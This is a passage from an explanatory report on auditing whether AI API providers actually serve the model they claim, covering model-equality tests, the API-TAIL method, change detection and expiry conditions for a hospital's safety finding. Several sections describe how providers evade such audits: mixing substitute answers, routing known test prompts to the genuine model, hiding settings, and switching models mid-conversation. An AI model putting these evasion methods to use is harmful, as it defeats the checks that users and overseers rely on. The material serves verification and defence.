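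Zhang and colleagues stress that such checks are probabilistic and don't establish intent, and they don't extend their findings to the other 14 services. But in safety tests, some endpoints seemed less harmful than the official model and others nearly twice as harmful, so a test run through a reseller can lead a hospital to overestimate or underestimate the official model's harmfulness.

Honest providers change their systems too, often without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. Their method detects new software or hardware as well as new weights, so some of these changes may have been harmless. If an endpoint changes once a year on average, at random times, it has about a 39 percent chance of changing in the six months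 after a test.

### Testing the returned text

A customer usually sees only the text that comes back, so checking whether the provider has swapped the model becomes a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, meaning that the endpoint gives each possible answer with the same probability as the claimed model. The checker collects answers, measures how far they are from what the claimed model would write, and rejects the null hypothesis if the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The check is complete if it rarely flags an honest provider (a low false-alarm rate) and sound if it usually catches a real swap (high power).

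Checking for identical answers can't confirm that two systems run the same model, because the same model can give different answers on different machines. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several providers with random sampling turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those of their own copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. Suppose two answers of 50 tokens from the genuine model to the same prompt agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the suspect endpoint. If one answer from each source also agree at 20 positions, the sources look the same. If they agree at only 12, the distance between the sources is

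20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16.

To see whether chance could explain this, the checker randomly splits all the answers into two groups many times and counts how often the groups are at least that far apart.

The test used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it had a median power of 77.4 percent against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked, and it nearly always caught a swap for an unrelated model. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Some of these endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's published weights than a different model's answers would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers in the study, and its endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that Together AI didn't see the results before publication.

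### How a provider can evade the test

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. The simplest method is to mix answers from a substitute model with answers from the genuine one. When a compressed copy of the model supplied a fifth of the answers, the power of Gao and colleagues' test fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the genuine model.

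A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can keep its settings secret, so a poor score might come from a different temperature (which controls how often a model picks less likely words) rather than a different model. Some APIs return the model's probabilities for each word, which make swaps much easier to detect, but a provider can stop returning them.

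Asking the model for its name doesn't help. Cai and colleagues made several models claim to be Llama by adding one sentence to the system prompt. Even without such an instruction, a model can misidentify itself. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of new conversations.

### API-TAIL

Providers may legitimately choose their own temperature, add a default system prompt or penalise repeated words, and each choice changes the text. A test that compares an endpoint with one reference set-up can therefore wrongly flag an honest provider, while a test that allows for every difference may miss a swapped model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish legitimate settings from swaps by using the fact that a legitimate setting shifts all the answers a little, whereas a partial swap makes a few answers very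 unusual.

The checker sends an endpoint 200 ordinary prompts and runs each answer through its own copy of the claimed model. The copy assigns a probability to every token in the answer. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The answer's score is

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation,

where the claimed model's own probabilities determine the expected surprisal and the standard deviation.

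For example, suppose that at each of 30 positions the claimed model would write a common word with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. It would write three rare words on average. Each extra rare word adds about 0.61 to *z*, so an answer with eight rare words, five more than average, scores 5 × 0.61, or just over 3. The claimed model would write eight or more about 0.8 percent of the time, so one such answer in 200 would not show that a different model was in use.

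The checker doesn't know the provider's temperature, and a higher temperature makes rare words more frequent in every answer. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of a shift that affects all the answers. If another model wrote 20 of the 200 answers, the fitted temperature changes only slightly, and many of the 20 may still stand out.

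The checker then counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, word penalties, system prompts and degrees of compression. For each configuration, they found the count that a batch of 200 answers from that configuration would exceed at most 5 percent of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

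The range of configurations greatly affects the test's results. In audits with short answers, the test flagged one model developer's own endpoint 26.9 percent of the time when Mei and colleagues left out the word penalties, and 3.5 percent of the time when they included them.

The evaluation covered 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate on each was at most 6.9 percent. The table shows the method's power to detect a substitute that wrote 10 percent of the 200 answers. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

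| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
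| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test detected a swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. In the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, which a developer might well keep using to save money or avoid moving its customers. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the test never detected the older release when it supplied 10 percent of the answers, even with 400 requests. When it supplied 25 percent, the test detected it only 7 percent of the time. The test did much better when another provider served the same older model, so a provider's settings can make a swap harder to detect, just as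 they can make an unswapped model look like a different one.

These figures have other limits. Mei and colleagues work at a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and chose the legitimate configurations themselves. They classed endpoints as honest based on the providers' own descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly swapping models, missing the swap would count as a success for the test. They simulated the partial swaps, generating the claimed model's share of the answers on their own machine. In their comparison, Gao and colleagues' test had no power against a 10 percent swap, but Mei and colleagues had adapted that test and given it only two answers per prompt.

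The test can also flag more honest endpoints than dishonest ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints secretly swap a tenth of their answers, and the test has a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 6.9 percent. It will flag about 35 dishonest endpoints and 66 honest ones. Most of the honest endpoints had much lower false-alarm rates than this, and a second audit with new prompts would clear most of the 66. But repetition doesn't help if a provider uses a legitimate setting that the threshold doesn't cover. One provider disclosed that it added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. The test almost never flagged endpoints serving a 4-bit compressed version of the Qwen model. Whether a compressed copy counts as the same system depends on the claim, so the checker has to decide that before choosing the configurations.

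### Models whose weights are secret

To run API-TAIL, the checker needs the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen or Gemma, but the hospital's supplier keeps its weights secret.

If the hospital buys access through a reseller, the developer's official API can replace the weights as a reference. *KBF* (2026) compares the reseller's endpoint with the official API, using questions near the limit of the claimed model's knowledge. The comparison caught all 155 of the swaps that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money, and rejected none of the 16 endpoints that were serving the right model. With only 16 such endpoints, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17 percent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that also estimates what share of the traffic goes to another model.

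Tian found a way around many of these checks. A reseller can let the genuine model answer the first four messages of a conversation and hand the rest to a cheaper one. Later messages cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, so the switch saves 52 to 61 percent of the bill. The cheaper model then imitates the style of the earlier answers. When a DeepSeek model took over from Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's chance of recognising the DeepSeek model fell from 97 to 72 percent. Its chance of recognising Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, fell from 87 to 54 percent.

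A long conversation also changes how a genuine model answers. When Tian used Gao and colleagues' test to compare answers from long conversations with reference answers from new ones, it wrongly rejected each of nine genuine models at least 55 percent of the time. Tian instead sends the same conversation to the official API several times and ranks the reseller's reply among the official ones by how typical it is of the claimed model. With four official replies, an honest reseller's reply ranks last one time in five, and four times in a row only once in 625. On two closed models, the method had a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent and caught 81 percent of the conversations in which the model had been switched after four comparisons.

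None of this helps if the developer itself swaps the model, because the official API would then serve the swapped model too. For a closed model, only attested inference gives the hospital direct evidence of which weights produced an answer, and without it the hospital has to trust what the developer says.

The evaluator can make it riskier for the developer to break that promise. During the test in protected hardware, the evaluator could also send the model 25 ordinary prompts, ten times each, and keep the answers. A month later it could send the same prompts from a customer's account and use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the two sets of answers. This would probably detect the developer replacing the model with an unrelated one for all traffic, but not for only a tenth of it. Each set of prompts can be used for only one comparison, because the developer could afterwards recognise them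 and send them to the tested model.

Detecting changes in a model is easier than identifying it, because the checker can compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and record the probabilities returned with it. This can detect a single step of further training. At one check an hour, it costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It finds prompts on which two or more possible next tokens are tied for most likely, so that a small change in the model visibly changes how often each one appears. Neither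 method shows whether the endpoint served the tested model in the first place, or whether a change made the model more dangerous.

If the board can check whether the claim is still true, it may not need to know whether the model is the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating evaluations through the public API. The evaluator held back 300 prompts for a later test and could send them from an ordinary account. Another clean result would support the claim even if the developer had replaced the model, as long as the developer didn't recognise the test.

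Outsiders cannot query a model that a company uses only internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such models are harder to monitor than public ones and, for agreements between states, suggests using interviews, whistleblowers, leaks and spies. Within one country, an evaluator embedded in the company could compare the hashes in its internal records with the hash of the tested model, but would see only the uses that the company had recorded.

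### When a finding should expire

Brundage and colleagues want outdated findings to lapse automatically, so they would have each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. They would also check more often the things that change faster. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each new release when it comes out, and use software to monitor an API's behaviour continuously.

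For the hospital claim, the evaluator could publish the finding with an end date six months after the test and the following conditions:

| Condition | Who checks it, and how | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings match the published hash | The hospital's software checks the signed statement with each reply; without protected hardware, the developer reports every change | The finding lapses for the changed system |
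| The hospital's requests all go to that system | The evaluator compares new answers with saved ones every month | The finding lapses unless the developer can explain the difference |
| The prompts still resemble real requests | The evaluator reviews a sample of reported misuse every three months | The evaluator writes new prompts and repeats the test |
| Nobody has found a way around the safeguards that the test didn't cover | The developer reports incidents, and the evaluator follows published research | The finding lapses at once |

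The public register of tests should show the current status, because a developer has little reason to quickly remove a good result from its own website. The second and fourth conditions are the weakest, because the monthly comparison can miss a partial swap and an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards may keep it secret.

The first condition, an unchanged hash, is easy to check but may be too strict, since even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. Information security and aviation already tie certificates to continuing conditions, but companies may update AI systems far more often than products in those industries. If every change required a new set of 300 prompts, which takes about six weeks to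 write, a developer that changes its system every month would almost never have a valid finding.

After a small change, the evaluator could run a quick check with 60 of its reserved prompts. If all 60 answers are clean, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is just under 5 percent. That is too high to support the original claim, but the check would expose a serious failure. The register could then mark the finding as provisional until the full test is finished. Each change should be measured against the version that the evaluator tested. If changes were measured against the previous version, a developer could replace most of the system in small steps without triggering a new test.

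The board also needs to decide what the hospital will do when a finding lapses, because its staff can't stop work for a month. Many providers offer version-pinned endpoints, which are supposed to keep serving the same model. The hospital's contract could require the developer to keep the tested version running until the new one has passed. The hospital would then have to wait for the developer's improvements, which might include a fix for a newly discovered way of getting dangerous help from the model.
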